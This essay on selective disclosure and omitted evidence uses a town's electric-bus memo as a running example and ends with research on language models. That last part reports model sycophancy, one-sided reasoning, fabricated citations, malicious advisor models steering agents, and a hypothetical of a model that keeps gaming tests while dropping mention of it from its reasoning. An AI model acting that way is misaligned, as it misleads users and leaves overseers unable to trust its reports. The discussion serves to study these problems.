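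Readers often consult several people to guard against selective reporting. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) explains when this fails. A reader can allow for a few people who report selectively, because their reports will differ from everyone else's. But if everyone in a group faces the same pressure to leave out the same kind of fact, their reports will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. This can happen even when every member means well and says nothing false.

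Davis illustrates this with a society divided into Greens and Blues. A third of facts seem to favor the Greens, a third the Blues, and a third are neutral. People in a Green city face social punishment if they mention more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Suppose nine facts, three of each kind, bear on a decision. Davis measures the quality of the discussion by its *entropy*, which is highest when all the facts get equal attention.

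| Who takes part | Facts that people mention | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| People under no pressure | All nine, equally often | 3.17 |
| Honest people who avoid punishment | All nine, but Blue facts a third as often | 3.03 |
| Green partisans | Only the six Green and neutral facts | 2.58 |

The honest people do better than the partisans because each can mention one Blue fact, and they don't all pick the same one. Davis warns against taking these invented numbers too seriously. The measure also covers only what people say, not what a listener could infer from it. A sophisticated listener who knows about the three-to-one limit can count each mention of a Blue fact three times and undo the distortion completely. The listener can't do this with the partisans, because knowing that they left out three Blue facts doesn't reveal what those facts were.

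Whether sophisticated readers avoid being misled depends on what they know about the group. Suppose ten people in the transport department each check one thing about the buses. Each check has a two-in-three chance of a favorable result if the case for the lease is good, and a one-in-three chance if it is bad. They all report favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones. The council starts out undecided and receives four favorable reports.

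- A naive council counts four favorable results, each of which doubles the odds, and puts the probability of a good case at 94%.
- A sophisticated council that knows ten people checked infers six unfavorable results, and puts it at 20%.
- A sophisticated council might think it equally likely that only four people checked and reported everything, or that ten checked and six kept quiet. It should put the probability at 51%, so the four reports have taught it almost nothing.

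A larger group makes the naive council's mistake worse. If 100 people check and the case is bad, about 33 will have a favorable result to report. A naive council that counts 33 independent results would put the odds of a good case at more than eight billion to one. A council that knows 100 people checked would infer that the other 67 results were unfavorable and correctly conclude, with even more certainty, that the case is bad.

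So sophisticated readers can avoid being misled if they know how many people checked and what those people leave out. Without that knowledge, they can avoid being badly misled only by giving up much of the information they could have gained from the reports. They then believe honest groups less than they should. If only four people had checked and all four had good news, the council should have believed them with 94% confidence, but its doubts keep its confidence at 51%.

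Group members may be in the hardest position, because someone who leaves out an awkward fact to avoid trouble may still assume that colleagues are reporting everything they know. As a partial remedy, Davis suggests that people tell each other how they filter what they say, on the principle that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind." This would help readers who had misjudged their colleagues more than those who can't work out what the filter implies.

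## Do opposing writers or disclosure rules correct for omissions?

Comparing several reports doesn't help a reader if every writer leaves out the same things. A writer who wants the opposite decision has a reason to include them, and under the right conditions this protects even a naive reader.

### Why an opponent can make up for a naive reader

In the bus trial that ends with a grade from 1 to 5, the analyst wants the largest possible budget. A taxpayers' group, which now also has a copy of the certificate, wants the smallest. The council is completely naive and assumes a 3 if nobody shows it the grade. The analyst therefore discloses a 4 or a 5, and the taxpayers' group discloses a 1 or a 2. Neither side gains by showing a 3, but the council already assumes that grade.

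The council's assumption about silence doesn't matter. If the council took silence to mean a 2, the analyst would disclose a 3, 4 or 5 and the taxpayers' group would disclose a 1.

Milgrom and Roberts made the general argument that a decision can't be an equilibrium if at least one informed party prefers the decision the council would make with all the evidence, because that party can bring about the fully informed decision by showing everything. When two parties want to move a budget in opposite directions, one of them always prefers the fully informed budget to a wrong one, because any wrong budget is either too high or too low.

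The argument requires that each side knows the truth and can prove it at no cost, and that the council draws the right conclusion once it has seen everything. The two sides must also want different things. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated reader. For example, two makers of electric buses may compete for the lease, but neither wants to tell the council that electric buses perform poorly in the cold.

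In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) relaxed the assumption that someone can prove the whole truth. They looked for rules that lead a decision maker to the right conclusion even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If he knows only that their preferences conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little for him to reach that conclusion.

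For example, suppose the analyst states how many of the 60 cold-morning departures the buses missed, and the taxpayers' group can respond with records of individual missed departures. The council's rule is to believe the analyst unless the records contradict the claim, in which case it assumes that no bus ran. If the true number is nine and the analyst says four, the group can refute the claim with five records. The analyst therefore does best to say nine, and nobody has to prove that the other 51 buses ran.

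Opposing writers may help less when the reader can't check what they say. In an experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, two equally informed senders with conflicting interests could, at a cost, misreport what they knew. Receivers made no better decisions with two senders than with one.

### A counter-memo with three reasons

Written rationales usually fail one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions, because neither side has room to show everything. Suppose the taxpayers' group has seen the same ten findings as the analyst and answers the memo with three reasons of its own:

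> The town should not lease the electric buses. In the trial they missed 9 of 60 departures on cold mornings. The battery runs out before the end of the longest route. The depot needs new wiring before it can charge them.

The council is better off knowing about the cold mornings, because it can now ask about them, but the two memos don't show which side the evidence as a whole favors. Suppose three of the ten findings favor the lease and seven count against it, and that each favorable finding doubles the odds of a good case while each unfavorable one halves them. Starting from 50%, a council that saw all ten findings would put the probability of a good case at 6%, while one that counts three reasons on each side would stay at 50%.

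If seven findings had been favorable and three unfavorable, the right answer would have been 94%, but the council would still have seen three reasons on each side. Even a sophisticated council would stay at 50%, because it could infer only that each side had at least three findings. It would learn more if one side had too few findings to fill its space.

Cao and Sun propose a way around this for readers who average whatever they see. Each side owns a separate set of studies, and an organizer assigns every study its own space before anyone knows the results. If the owner withholds a result, its space stays blank, and the owner can't fill it with a better one. Suppose each side has run ten tests of the buses, with three favorable results each. The analyst publishes its three favorable results, and the taxpayers' group publishes its seven unfavorable ones. The council sees ten results, three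 of them favorable, which is the correct proportion.

In Cao and Sun's example, a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate publishes only 9s and the other only 4s. With reserved spaces and many observations, the published average approaches 5. If the advocates can move unused space to the results they like, each fills half the page and the published average is 6.5.

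The design assumes a naive reader who averages the published results and infers nothing from the missing ones. Cao and Sun point out that experiments support the idea that readers are not skeptical enough, but not that they follow this exact rule. Equal space also gives the right answer only when both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. If one side's favorable results tend to lie further from the truth, that side should get less than half the space. Someone must also register the studies in advance and stop their owners from adding new ones, which would be difficult if the evidence were reasons a writer thinks up rather than studies.

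### When a second writer makes the first disclose less

The discussion so far has assumed that disclosing evidence takes no money or effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when it does, a second writer can do harm. The argument starts from the fact that when two people disagree, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other closer to their own view.

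For instance, suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the buses are good, and the council thinks the chance is 40%. A new test has a two-in-three chance of a favorable result if the buses are good and a one-in-three chance if they are bad. A favorable result would raise the council's estimate to 57%, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 25%. The analyst thinks a favorable result is 60% likely and so expects the council's estimate to end up at 44% on average, while the council expects it to stay at 40% on average.

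When disclosure is costly, some writers stay silent even though their evidence is better than the reader will assume. In the earlier example, where disclosing a score cost 0.3, analysts with scores just below 0.6 stayed silent, and the council assumed their scores were 0.3. If another writer is going to provide evidence anyway, these analysts expect it to raise the council's estimate, so they and some analysts with higher scores have less reason to disclose.

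This can leave the reader worse off even when the second writer is an opponent. Suppose the taxpayers' group obtains the printout three times in four and can publish it for free.

| | Analyst alone | Analyst and opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the analyst discloses | Above 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Scores the opponent discloses | None | Three quarters of those below 0.6 |
| Council's estimate if nobody discloses | 0.3 | 0.6 |
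| Share of scores the council sees | 40% | 55% |
| Council's average squared error | 0.018 | 0.027 |

The opponent's silence suggests that the bus has a better score, so the council's estimate after silence rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Analysts with scores between 0.6 and 0.9 then stop paying to disclose. The council sees more scores than before, but those it doesn't see are now a mixture of very bad ones that the opponent never found and good ones that weren't worth the 0.3 cost of reporting. In this example, the opponent helps the council only if the opponent finds the printout more than about nine times in ten.

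Kartik and colleagues analyze a model in which each writer may have separate evidence about a yes-or-no question. They too find that the reader can be worse off with two opposed writers than with one. The 2026 version of this work, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, again finds that additional writers impede disclosure when it is costly.

The effect reverses if writers face a penalty for hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined 70 million dollars in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. A writer who faces such a penalty conceals evidence only if silence makes the reader much too optimistic. A second writer's evidence tends to correct that optimism, so each writer gains less from concealment and both disclose more. If concealment carries no penalty and disclosure takes no expense or effort, each writer discloses the same evidence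 as they would alone. A council that invites a counter-memo should therefore make it easy for both sides to document their findings, and could penalize omissions that come to light later.

Public information can also discourage disclosure. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) found in a model and a laboratory experiment that senders disclose less when a public signal is favorable, because receivers then judge silent senders less harshly. Receivers can end up less informed than without the signal. The loss is greatest when the signal is accurate enough to change beliefs but too noisy to replace the missing disclosure.

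### Questioning the writer

A critic can also attack a memo without offering evidence about the buses, by asking questions that make the analyst look evasive. Courts allow this in cross-examination. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models how such questioning affects a court's decisions.

In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant each choose how hard to look for evidence. There is always one unreliable piece of evidence, and sometimes also a decisive one. A plaintiff who finds both can hide the decisive piece if it is unfavorable and show only the unreliable one. If the defendant hasn't found the decisive piece, the defendant's lawyer can still question the plaintiff. Dishonest plaintiffs are more likely to fail the questioning, but honest ones sometimes fail too.

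The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, so he or she chooses the harshest questions that will still persuade the court. When a plaintiff fails, the court thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true, so ruling for the defendant is no more accurate than ruling for the plaintiff. Some of the errors that used to favor plaintiffs now favor defendants, but the total number of errors stays the same.

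Accuracy falls because both sides also look for less evidence. The defendant can rely on questioning instead, and the plaintiff is less likely to win with the evidence it finds. In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, the claim is equally likely to be true or false, the unreliable evidence is right 70% of the time, and decisive evidence exists in half of cases.

| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination, then questions from the plaintiff's own lawyer |
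|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest plaintiff fails | – | 44% | 5% |
| Dishonest plaintiff fails | – | 85% | 55% |
| Court decides correctly | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

In the last column, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask follow-up questions (redirect examination). These let many honest plaintiffs and some dishonest ones repair their testimony. The defendant's lawyer can no longer succeed with questions that trip up almost everyone, so the court learns more from a failure.

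The improvement over no questioning is small and not guaranteed. With a different set of possible questions, which more often made plaintiffs look dishonest, the court decided correctly 71.7% of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with follow-up questions, both below the 76.8% with no questioning. These numbers come from a model, so they show what can happen, not how often it happens in real courts.

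A council that lets critics question the analyst's honesty should at least let the analyst reply. It could also ask the questions itself. In the model, a neutral court that could ask the same questions would learn as much as it does from both lawyers together. Either way, the council should be wary if critics focus on what the analyst might be hiding when they could have tested a bus on a cold morning.

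### Making disclosure mandatory

If opposing writers don't reliably correct omissions, a reader could require writers to disclose evidence. Disclosure laws are common; for example, some make restaurants post hygiene grades. Farina and colleagues used their urn experiment to estimate what would happen if every sender had to show exactly K balls.

With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, the rule would change very little because senders already filled at least 95% of the available space. Similarly, an analyst with ten findings would give the same three reasons with or without a rule requiring three.

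The rule matters more when senders have room to show all their evidence, because they often leave some of the space blank. Farina and colleagues simulated the treatment in which each sender had one ball and could show or hide it. They sorted the real senders into three groups and calculated how often each group showed each kind of ball. They then drew receivers' guesses at random from distributions that matched the experiment. The simulated informativeness was 0.32, close to the 0.31 observed in the experiment.

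Informativeness stayed at 0.32 when every simulated sender had to show the ball. It rose to 0.34 in another version, where receivers were also assumed to judge each ball correctly on average because nobody could have hidden anything.

The gain is so small partly because some silences were informative. Deception-averse senders, who made up 18% of this treatment's senders, tended to hide a favorable ball if it came from a yellow urn. Suppose such a sender draws an A from a yellow urn, which happens one time in ten. Silence correctly makes the receiver more doubtful, whereas a sender who has to show the A makes the receiver wrongly confident that the urn is red. Across all senders, Farina and colleagues estimate that the rule would lower the informativeness of senders' actions by about 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three.

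The case for mandatory disclosure would be stronger if fewer senders were averse to deception. Mandatory disclosure would probably also do less harm in a written rationale than in the experiment, where senders couldn't add a comment. A writer who has to report a misleading result can explain why it is misleading.

Requiring people to publish whatever they find may also lead them to look for less evidence. Fluet and Lanzi note that being allowed to withhold bad results is often an important part of the incentive to investigate. If a town makes its analyst publish every test, for example, the analyst may run fewer tests.

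### Rules about what a rationale must contain

When writers select evidence, a rule has to limit their choice. The simplest rules change how many reasons writers give or which subjects they cover.

| Rule | Version for the bus memo | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more reasons (raise K) | Six reasons instead of three | Readers may not take them all in |
| Set fixed questions (reduce N) | Running costs, winter reliability and range | The reader may not know what to ask |
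| Ask for a compressed summary | The average saving on all ten routes | The average hides detail, and someone has to check it |

Farina and colleagues write that raising K always helps the receiver, as when a recruiter asks for two letters of recommendation instead of one. This is right in theory if readers can absorb the extra material, but the experiment supports it less consistently. When K rose from one to three, receivers' guesses became much more informative with ten balls but slightly less so with 50. The fall isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that two more reasons help people when the writer has 50 to choose from.

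Fixed questions remove the writer's choice of what to report, but that choice is sometimes useful to the reader. In the urn example, the best three of ten findings were more informative than three the writer hadn't chosen, though the best three of 50 were much less informative. Fixed questions are therefore most valuable when the writer could have found dozens of reasons. The reader also doesn't have to guess how many there were. To cover subjects it hasn't thought of, the council could end the form by asking for the strongest reason against the lease, though the analyst would still choose which reason to give.

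Nutrition labels and bond ratings are examples of compressed summaries. A summary works very well for the running costs, because the average over ten routes is more accurate than the figure for the best route, even after the council corrects for selection. It's harder to see how anyone could average a cost saving, a quieter ride and a missed departure without making the judgment the council is supposed to make.

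A reader can also refuse to consider some evidence. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, explain why a court might do this even when the evidence is relevant. Suppose a defendant has a video that shows him 20 miles from a shop 40 minutes before someone robbed it. At face value, the video favors innocence. But jurors might think that only a guilty person would produce it, or that only an innocent one would. If the defendant guesses wrong about how they will interpret it, the video can mislead them.

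Bull and Watson conclude that a court worried about the worst case should exclude evidence if what its disclosure suggests about the defendant could outweigh its face value. They also conclude that the court should sometimes admit two documents only together. By the same reasoning, the council might accept the summer reliability figures only with the winter ones.

### Letting the reader choose what to check

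Checking every claim may take too long, but a well-chosen check can still help a lot. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can verify only one of the relevant facts. The speaker always wants the listener to say yes and faces no penalty for lying.

Suppose a bus has a reliability score and a range score, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The council wants to lease it if the two add up to at least 1, but has time to check only one. If it ignores the analyst, the best it can do is check reliability and lease the bus if that score is at least 1/2. It then makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

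The council does better if it requires the analyst to show one score of at least 2/3. The analyst picks the score and the council verifies it. One time in nine, this rule approves a bus whose other score is very low, and one time in 18 it rejects a bus with two decent scores. The total error rate is one in six, which Glazer and Rubinstein prove is the lowest possible. The rule works because its higher standard compensates for letting the analyst choose the evidence.

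Some mistakes are unavoidable with a single check. Suppose the council wants only buses that are good in both reliability and range. An analyst whose bus is good in only one of these can make the same claims as an analyst whose bus is good in both. Whichever one the council checks, it will miss a bus that is good only in that respect. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, with two facts to consider, the best rule leads to mistakes at most a third of the time.

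In other cases, the council should choose what to check at random. Suppose running costs, reliability and range are each equally likely to be good or bad, and the council wants at least two of them to be good. It can ask the analyst to name two good ones, check one of them at random, and approve the bus if the claim holds up. Buses that are good in two or three respects always pass, but so do half of those that are good in only one. The council therefore makes the wrong decision on about 19% of buses, compared with 25% under the best rule without random checks.

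The council doesn't have to commit to such a rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that there is always an optimal rule the listener would still want to follow after hearing the speaker. But the council needs to know which facts matter and how they combine, and it must be able to verify whichever fact it picks.

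## Do these results hold for rationales that language models write or read?

The bus analyst might ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to draft the memo. A council member might ask another model whether the memo is convincing. The theory of disclosure assumes a writer who holds evidence, wants a particular decision and chooses what to show. A language model may not want anything in that sense, and it can make evidence up. Most research on model-written rationales was done for other purposes, so it only partly tests the theory.

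### Do models leave out the other side?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put about 6,200 questions to six models. Half the questions had a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, and half were matters of judgment, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Each model answered a neutral version of each question and versions in which the user or an authority, such as a Stanford professor, hinted at a different answer. The model answered each version once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning.

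Feng and colleagues then coded the reasoning of three small models in cases where the final answer followed the hint. On matters of judgment, the most common pattern was one-sided reasoning, which listed the merits of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks and any counterarguments. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning more often supported a different answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one.

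Readers would have trouble spotting this from the style, because length, vocabulary, grammar and tone were nearly the same with and without a hint. But the researchers checked for this pattern only in answers that followed the hint. The reasoning behind other answers may be just as one-sided, so the result doesn't show that the hint caused the omissions.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, measured one-sidedness by counting words. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews as positive or negative, news articles by topic, and short encyclopedia descriptions by type (such as album or company), and explained each choice. Patil also trained a simple classifier that gives each word or two-word phrase a weight for or against each category. For each text, Patil took up to five words that counted most strongly for a category and up to five that counted most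 strongly against it, and checked how many of them the explanation mentioned.

| Texts | Words for, correct answers | Words against, correct answers | Words for, incorrect answers | Words against, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia descriptions | 52% | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| News articles | 53% | 15% | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 13% | 21% | 20% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was correct, its explanations mentioned favorable words two to four times as often as unfavorable ones. The unfavorable words still seem to have affected its answers. Accuracy was 87.7% when Patil deleted them from the news articles, compared with 85.4% when Patil deleted random words.

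The classifier weighs words for or against the category it assigned. If it labeled a film review positive and DeepSeek-R1 labeled it negative, the words "against" are the ones that favor DeepSeek-R1's answer. The explanations of incorrect answers may therefore be one-sided too, even though they look more balanced in the last two columns.

The study compares correct answers with incorrect ones, using an outside classifier as the standard. It can't show which words DeepSeek-R1 relied on, so it doesn't measure deliberate omission. Also, someone who asks why a review is positive hasn't asked for signs that it might be negative.

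Models leave out relevant reasons even when they have no side to argue for. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain why requests were denied under a set of rules. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing for two reasons, each sufficient on its own: its assets were over the limit, and it already owned a suitable home. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would still reject it because of the home.

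The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences, which works like a small K. That limit may explain some of the omissions, since asking for every applicable rule helped nearly all the open models (those anyone can download and run). When several rules barred a request and the explanation fully covered at least one true reason, a person who acted on it would still have been denied 37% of the time. The strongest commercial models did much better, citing enough for the person to get a different decision in 92% to 99% of such cases.

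### True but selective, or simply false

These omissions are different from the errors that people usually worry about in model-written text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading output by how it misleads:

| How it misleads | What it means | Example from the bus memo |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Producing false content | Inventing a 30% saving on running costs |
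| Omission | Failing to give relevant true information | Leaving the reliability heading blank |
| Pragmatic distortion | Saying true things that mislead through framing or emphasis | Giving the best three of ten findings |

Shi and colleagues list selective evidence under pragmatic distortion, so their last two categories roughly match concealment and selection. They reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. All 50 tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main focus. A model could therefore score very well on tests of truthfulness and still write a memo as selective as the analyst's.

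The gap is understandable, because a tester can check a false statement against the facts but must decide what the model should have said before testing for omission. Arunkumar could do this because a program could list every rule that barred a request, but nobody has such a list for most rationales.

Fabrication also undermines the theory, because unraveling and the inferences about selection both assume that the reader can check what the writer shows. In the urn example, a reader who sees an A from a writer with one finding puts the probability of a good case at 82%. If a writer without an A invents one a fifth of the time, and the reader can't tell, an A appears in 56% of good cases and 28% of bad ones, so the probability falls to 67%. If every writer without an A invented one, an A would carry no information.

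Checking the claim brings the probability back to 82%, so a reader who checks each claim in a model-written memo can still use the results on disclosure. A citation that looks right doesn't confirm a claim, because the model may have fabricated it. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the share of fabricated citations ranged from 6% to over 90%. Those studies tested older models, but the wide range suggests that a reader can't assume a low rate without testing the particular model and task.

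### How many reasons did the model have?

Readers rarely know how many candidate reasons (N) a human writer chose from, and N is harder to guess when the writer uses a model. The council sees three reasons whether or not the analyst used a model, but a model can list 50 candidates in less time than the analyst needs to think of one. The analyst can also ask for several drafts and send only the most persuasive.

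In the earlier example, an author who lost 0.02 for each candidate reason kept searching until they found an A. Using a language model to search brings that loss close to zero, so even authors who would once have stopped early can keep going. Reasons that are easy to find even for a bad case, such as a plausible general benefit of electric buses, lose the most value as evidence. A measured result from the trial keeps more of its value because the model can't produce another trial by writing more text.

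Readers can run a model again, which they can't do with a human analyst. A council member could give the same model the published facts about diesel buses and ask for the best three reasons to lease those instead. If the result is just as impressive, three good reasons from this model are weak evidence. This test gives a rough idea of how strong a case the model can make for the wrong option, which readers of human-written rationales usually don't have. It works only if the council member has roughly the same information that the analyst gave the model.

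### When the writer's aim is unclear

The theory also requires the reader to know which way the writer leans, but a model can produce the same sentence for several reasons. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model tells a user there is strong clinical evidence for a supplement. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. Training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, or it may have an objective that a false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. As with the speakers who reported the same three heads for different reasons, a reader should respond differently in each case.

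If the analyst asks a model for a persuasive memo and chooses among the drafts, the memo serves the analyst's aim. The council can treat it like a memo the analyst wrote alone, but with a larger N.

A sycophantic model tends to agree with whatever its user seems to believe. The experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how much this can reduce the value of its agreement as evidence. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer that the user suggested, on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

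| Model | Answering immediately | After writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% |

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of being right, and the model always agrees with a correct suggestion. If it also agrees with 1% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the user's chance of being right to 99%. If it agrees with 51% of wrong ones, the chance rises only to 66%. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

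Writing out the reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, it also gave the user an argument for it. A user who treats that argument as independent support is counting their own opinion twice. Asking the question without revealing a preferred answer avoids this problem.

A model may also omit findings without favoring either side, as in Arunkumar's study, and skepticism can then be a mistake. In the earlier example, silence from an analyst who had probably checked raised the chance of a problem on cold mornings from 50% to 80%. If a model had instead summarized the trial and left out half of the good findings and half of the bad ones, its silence about cold mornings should leave the council's estimate at 50%. If the council thinks the selective analyst and the indifferent model are equally likely to have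 written the memo, silence should raise the estimate to 67%.

### Penalizing a model for admitting something

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is useful for supervision because the model sometimes mentions behavior there that the answer wouldn't reveal. Training could discourage such mentions. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem, and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then starts to penalize reasoning that mentions a shortcut. The model still takes 40 shortcuts but now mentions only 10. When the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one has risen from 14% (10 of 70) to 33% (30 of 90).

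The penalty works like a disclosure cost, except that it applies only to admitting bad news. A developer who counted only mentions of shortcuts would think their use had fallen by two thirds.

Training makes penalized text less common, so it can produce the same pattern even if the model doesn't plan to hide anything. In either case, the absence of such text from the reasoning becomes less reassuring to a reader.

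### Do models discount an interested source?

A reader who knows that a writer has a stake should give the writer's selected evidence less weight. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested whether language models are sensitive to a source's incentives. In controlled settings, the models were good at discounting sources that had a stake, but they did worse with realistic material such as online advertising.

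Robinson and colleagues tested a more practical kind of vigilance in six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model worked as an agent on 24 tasks. Each task was to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw without adding a new one. A second model, GPT-5, gave advice at each step. It had information on which choice was best and instructions either to recommend that choice or to steer the agent away from it.

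Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, while malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

The agents often followed malicious advice, but this doesn't seem to be because they couldn't judge it. When asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54, so they could tell the two apart fairly well.

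The researchers then tried two protections. The first was a sentence in the agent's instructions warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. The second was a procedure that keeps the advice away from the part of the system that decides. One query extracts the suggested action, a second rates that action without seeing the advisor's argument, a third chooses an action independently, and a formula combines the results. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

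| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate evaluation | 67% | 74% |

The warning helped against malicious advisors but did almost as much harm with helpful ones. If half of all advisors were malicious, the warning would raise the agents' average success only from 61% to 62%. If the agents ignored all advice, their average success would be 71%.

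Separate evaluation comes close to doing that. Trust in the advisor starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 after a favorable rating v. The agent follows the advisor over its own choice only if trust exceeds its estimated chance of succeeding alone. For an agent with a 70% chance, that requires a rating of about 0.9. The average helpful rating of 0.54 raises trust only to 0.57, so in a task with a single decision the agent keeps its own choice. The procedure blocks bad arguments effectively, but it also blocks a lot of good advice.

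Unlike in a disclosure game, the advisor in this experiment could lie, and the agent knew only that the advice was a suggestion from an outside advisor. Even the warning didn't tell the agent which way the advisor was biased. The results show that the agents trusted strangers too much, which is a different error from giving too much weight to the best three findings of someone with a known interest.

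### Can model judges recognize cherry-picking?

Developers also use models to judge factual claims or other models' output. Xu (2026) studied judges that could see evidence both for and against a claim in *Cherry-pick Override*. The 150 main test claims came from a fact-checking dataset, whose annotators had labeled the evidence for each as conflicting or cherry-picked. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

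Four judges gave a one-sided verdict on 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims. A panel of three models deciding by majority vote did so on 18.7%. The judges had three examples and detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", including an instruction not to force such cases into one direction. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

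These judges saw the evidence on both sides and did the cherry-picking themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge notices evidence that someone else withheld. The cases with insufficient evidence are a closer test, and the judges gave one-sided verdicts on them about as often as when the evidence conflicted. Xu warns that no one has independently checked the labels for conflicting evidence, so some of the one-sided verdicts on cases with that label may be defensible.

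Xu also asked the judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two judges that gave usable answers reported the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier given a one-sided verdict. They reported a conflict in less than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict was correct.

Arunkumar found that whether a judge spots a flawed explanation can depend on the question it is asked. Judges asked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, including those that left out another bar to the request. A strong judge did spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The bus memo's reasons are true, so a council member who wants a model to assess the memo would do better to ask whether the council could follow its advice and still regret the lease, and what else the trial must have measured.

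Across these studies, models could often make the relevant judgment when asked a separate question, but didn't apply it otherwise. Similarly, most of Enke's participants could estimate a hidden number when asked about it directly.

Models also seem able to weigh evidence reasonably well when they eventually see all of it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London criminal trials in three rounds, with the most incriminating items either first or last. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with those of an ideal Bayesian reader. Small models did worse. The researchers didn't permanently withhold any evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a model would allow for missing evidence.

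### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to have language models play a verifiable disclosure game while the experimenter varies N and K. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest language-model setting is MixTalk, a game in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model has private information about several attributes of a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes a message to a second model, and can describe each attribute truthfully, exaggerate it, lie about it or leave it out. The second model can check some of the claims, which lowers its payoff, and then estimates every attribute. Each claim lowers the first model's payoff, and a perfectly reliable check that contradicts the claim lowers it further.

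Five models played against each other in all three settings. Those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders also switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting depending on how claims could be checked, so making claims easier to check may partly replace one kind of misleading message with another.

MixTalk includes a measure of how skeptically a receiver treats omissions, which Mahmud and colleagues call *pessimism*. It is the average value of the omitted attribute minus the receiver's estimate, weighted by importance. In the game with a secret number from 1 to 5, the average is 3. People without feedback guessed 2.24 after silence, so they would have scored 0.76. The hidden numbers actually averaged 1.73, so accurate guesses would have scored 1.27. If models played that game, the same calculation would show whether they are more or less trusting than people.

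Pessimism doesn't help if the receiver misunderstands what an omission implies. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, the sender of an insurance claim leaves out the patient's risk factors to make the symptoms seem more important. The receiver is pessimistic about the missing risk factors, but associates the omission with more severe complaints and assesses the claim too favorably.

MixTalk can't show whether the results on selection hold for language models. Its sender has a reason other than concealment to omit an attribute, because each claim lowers the sender's payoff. The sender can also lie about attributes that the receiver can't check, and it has no fixed limit on how many attributes it can describe.

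A simpler experiment would use the urn game. The experimenter would show a model an A and tell it that the sender had one, ten or 50 balls and always showed the best one. The experimenter could compare the model's answers with the correct probabilities of 0.82, 0.60 and 0.50, and with the human average of 0.64 for 50 balls. The letters and percentages should be changed, because the model may have seen the original game in its training data.

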